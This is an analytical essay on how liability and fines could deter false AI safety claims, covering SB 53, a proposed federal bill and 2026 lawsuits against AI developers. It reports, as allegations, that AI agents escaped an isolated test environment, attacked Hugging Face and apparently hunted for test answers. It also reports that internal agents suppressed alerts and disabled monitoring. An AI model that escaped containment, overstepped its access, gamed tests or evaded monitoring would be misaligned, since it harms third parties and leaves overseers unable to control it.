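In the earlier example, the lender sold a $240,000 first mortgage as the only debt on the house. If an investor who knew about the second loan would have paid $225,000, the lender gains $15,000 by hiding it. Suppose the borrower then defaults and the house brings in $150,000. If the investor enforces the promise, the lender has to return $240,000 for a mortgage worth $150,000, and loses $90,000. Hiding the second loan is therefore unprofitable only if the lender has more than a one in six chance of having to buy the mortgage back.

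Slow discovery kept that chance low. While house prices rose, borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance, and nobody had much reason to look for false statements in the files of repaid loans. For a pooled loan, the right to demand a buy-back usually belonged to a trustee, who gained little by searching for faults. To force the trustee to act, investors generally needed the support of the holders of a quarter of the pool. New York's highest court ruled in 2015 that the six-year limit for suing over a seller's promises about its loans starts when the seller makes them, even if nobody discovers the fault until later.

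By the time the buy-back demands arrived, many sellers could not pay. Defaults rose across the country at once, so a seller faced claims on thousands of loans in the same few months. New Century admitted in February 2007 that it had set aside too little money for buy-backs, and it filed for bankruptcy in April.

The promise worked better when buyers could enforce it quickly. Some buyers of loans from the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied could return a loan that soon became delinquent. A missed payment is easy to prove, and the seller was probably still in business at that point. Investors could also sue large banks that survived the crisis, as FHFA sued Nomura, but the judgment in that case came at least eight years after the sales.

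Liability after the fact can therefore support self-attestation only if the claim is specific enough to be false and a person or agency that can prove it false has the right to sue. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must also exceed what whoever made the claim gained from it.

### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

Mortgage investors rarely examined a loan file until the borrower had defaulted. Under SB 53, California can penalise a false safety claim before anyone has been hurt, which suits dangers that are rare and enormous. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks.

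The ban extends beyond system cards, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. It also covers misleading statements, so a developer could break it with a true sentence that leaves out something important.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive may sincerely believe that a model is harmless, but that belief is hardly reasonable if nobody has tested the model. A developer that tested thoroughly and learned six months later that a new method could draw out a dangerous ability would probably be exempt.

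The good-faith exception is sensible because developers can be honestly wrong about their own models. But it also makes false claims about a model's abilities hard to punish, since a developer can always argue that its estimate was reasonable at the time. False claims about the testing a developer did are harder to defend. For example, a developer that ran tests for a week and reported a month of testing would struggle to show good faith.

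The exception was one of several late concessions to the bill's opponents. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers face these fines for false statements and for failing to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general enforces the fines, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), so a customer or watchdog group that spots a false statement has to persuade the state to act.

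### The narrower federal proposal

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would also require audits, has a weaker rule on false statements.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management and, for large developers, about following the framework | The report a developer publishes with a model |
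| Fault required | The statement was materially false or misleading, unless it was reasonable and in good faith | The developer knew that it was inaccurate or gave a false impression |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately |
| Who can sue | California's attorney general | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports |

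Suppose a contractor wrongly grades 400 dangerous answers as safe, and an executive signs the system card without asking anyone to check. California could argue under SB 53 that publishing the unchecked result was unreasonable. Under the federal bill, the government would have to prove that the developer knew the result was wrong, so executives would be safer from penalties if they didn't ask for a check.

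The bill's audits would partly make up for this, because a developer that had received an auditor's report of the 400 errors could hardly deny knowing about them. The U.S. House text also requires developers to follow their frameworks and sets the same maximum fine for failing to. But the bill's rule on false statements would not cover those made in an interview or in the framework itself.

### Fines and revenues

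A developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. The market leaders now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and a company earning $50 billion a year makes $1 million about every ten minutes.

Whether a fine deters a lie depends more directly on what the company gains from lying. In the earlier example, deterring a false report worth $20 million to a developer required a $400 million fine, because the chance of detection was only 5%. Even if California caught every false statement, a single $1 million fine would not deter this developer. A court would have to find more than 20 violations for the fines to exceed the gain, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations.

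The federal bill counts violations by the day. If a court treated a false system card as a continuing violation until the developer corrected it, the developer could be fined up to $365 million for a year online. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $18 million, slightly less than the gain. With a 10% chance, it would be $36.5 million, enough to make the lie unprofitable. Courts need not impose the maximum, though, so the deterrent would probably be weaker.

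A developer caught lying could suffer other losses besides a fine. Customers might leave, governments might stop trusting the company's reports, and a court might order changes that delay its next model. For a large developer, these losses could far exceed $1 million, but like the fine, they depend on somebody discovering the lie.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees are among the few people who can both discover a false safety claim and prove it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide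 an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

These protections have gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although a contractor might run the test that a developer misreports. The listed recipients of reports do not include journalists. An engineer outside the safety staff may have to rely on an older California law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this law protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government. It would probably cover a report that a system card was false, but might not cover a report of a danger that broke no rule.

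Even a small chance that each employee will speak up can make a large lie risky. Suppose 30 people know that a developer cut its tests short, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^30 = 45%.

At that rate, a fine of about $44 million, rather than $400 million, would deter the $20 million lie. But colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent, and the true chance of detection could be much lower. A developer could also reduce that chance by telling fewer people.

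### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A dispute over OpenAI's system cards shows how a definite promise helps outsiders. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Under the framework, OpenAI would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would assign the model to one of three risk tiers, which would determine the safeguards.

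In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not give a tier for any of the four dangers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that framework it gave Astra its highest rating for cyber danger. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

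The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. This is the most serious part of the allegation, because OpenAI could argue that its published cyber rating gives readers much the same information as a cyber tier, but it has no similar answer for loss of control.

The published system cards omit the tiers, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately. If it never did, it may have failed to follow its framework. If it did, the system cards may still fall short of SB 53's requirement to summarise the results adequately. Neither failure would necessarily involve a false statement, although OpenAI's assurance that it complies could be misleading if a court found that it did not.

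The Midas Project can't bring an SB 53 case itself. If the attorney general brought one and a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

California has sued OpenAI over a different set of assurances. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but AI agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The state says there were about 700 agents and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and believes they were looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

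California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena on 30 September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

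OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with the attorney general (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

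The complaint's title page lists California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on ending public nuisances as legal bases, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets the state rely on violations of other laws.

The older law has advantages for the state. To get a court order against a misleading business practice, California generally has to show that the practice was likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to. The state is also asking for any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations. Taking back those profits would not be enough to deter a company that expected to escape detection most of the time, because it would keep the profits whenever it wasn't caught. But the prospect of a court order to change how it tests models could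 matter more to OpenAI than money.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. If it found that a misleading assurance had reached a million customers and counted a violation for each customer, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

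Some of the alleged assurances are specific enough to test. OpenAI's records should show whether anyone monitored the experiments throughout, so a claim of "constant" oversight could be proved false. But whether its safeguards were "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and each side will call experts to argue it.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The disclosures would be misleading if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were all of them, and less clearly so if it had described them as examples or used a narrower definition of an incident. A court would need the full list of incidents and the wording of each disclosure to decide.

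California says it has had trouble getting that list. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, even an attorney general with subpoena powers can struggle to prove what happened inside a developer, so records that an outsider already holds are more valuable.

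### A lawsuit based on developers' own warnings

Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

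The complaint mainly accuses the companies of dangerous conduct, not of lying about the dangers, and it relies on their candour. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and similar warnings by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post citing Reuters, reports that Meta declined to comment and that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

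The groups must first show that they have the right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the attorney general need not have. The groups argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies' models could cause. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. Even if the groups can sue, a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry's research under a general business statute.

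Florida has made a less sweeping request. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, again citing Reuters, reports that the request is pending. It also reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing, until it added safeguards. That pause would be a larger change than any fine under SB 53 seems likely to produce, but the filing may not have caused it, because the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI reasons to pause.

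### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company that fears being sued over its statements can make fewer of them. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

The recent lawsuits make this worry more plausible. The nonprofits have used executives' frankest warnings as evidence against their companies. Boone notes that California's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might advise a company that finds a similar fault to describe it in less detail.

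Penalties are especially likely to encourage weaker promises in safety frameworks, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own rules and then penalises them for breaking them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune*. If OpenAI's framework had promised only to consider loss of control "where appropriate", the missing tiers would have been much harder to criticise. Companies have quietly weakened promises since SB 53 took effect, but nobody has yet shown that liability is a cause. They also did so before the law, and competition pushes them in the same direction.

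Vague wording does not always protect whoever makes a false statement. Nomura's sale documents stated only that the loans "generally" met the lenders' criteria, and the court still found the statement false. But the judge could compare each loan with the lender's written rules. A developer that promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word gives a judge no such standard.

Liability can lead companies to disclose more if the law punishes omissions as well as false statements. Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving important facts out of its registration statement. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's November 2026 filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company worried only about saying too much would have left this warning out. Such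 warnings can become boilerplate, though, and this one does little to help investors judge how likely a catastrophe is.

SB 53 partly penalises silence by requiring large developers to address ten topics and summarise their test results. It could require more precise answers, as a mortgage form requires an income in dollars. For example, it could make developers state how many tests they planned and how many they finished, how many hours the tests took, and how often a model had left its test environment in the past year. A developer that wrote only "extensive testing" would then have failed to answer. If California had required a yearly count of escapes under a fixed definition, it could have compared OpenAI's published figure with the company's records without arguing over what the public had understood.

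Lawmakers could also penalize broken promises less than false statements about the past. A developer that promises a month of outside testing may later have a good reason to change its plan. If it announces the change and the reason before releasing the model, a small penalty or none would encourage it to keep making ambitious promises. A developer that reports a month of testing when the testers had only a week has no such excuse, and lawmakers could reserve the heaviest fines for false reports like this.
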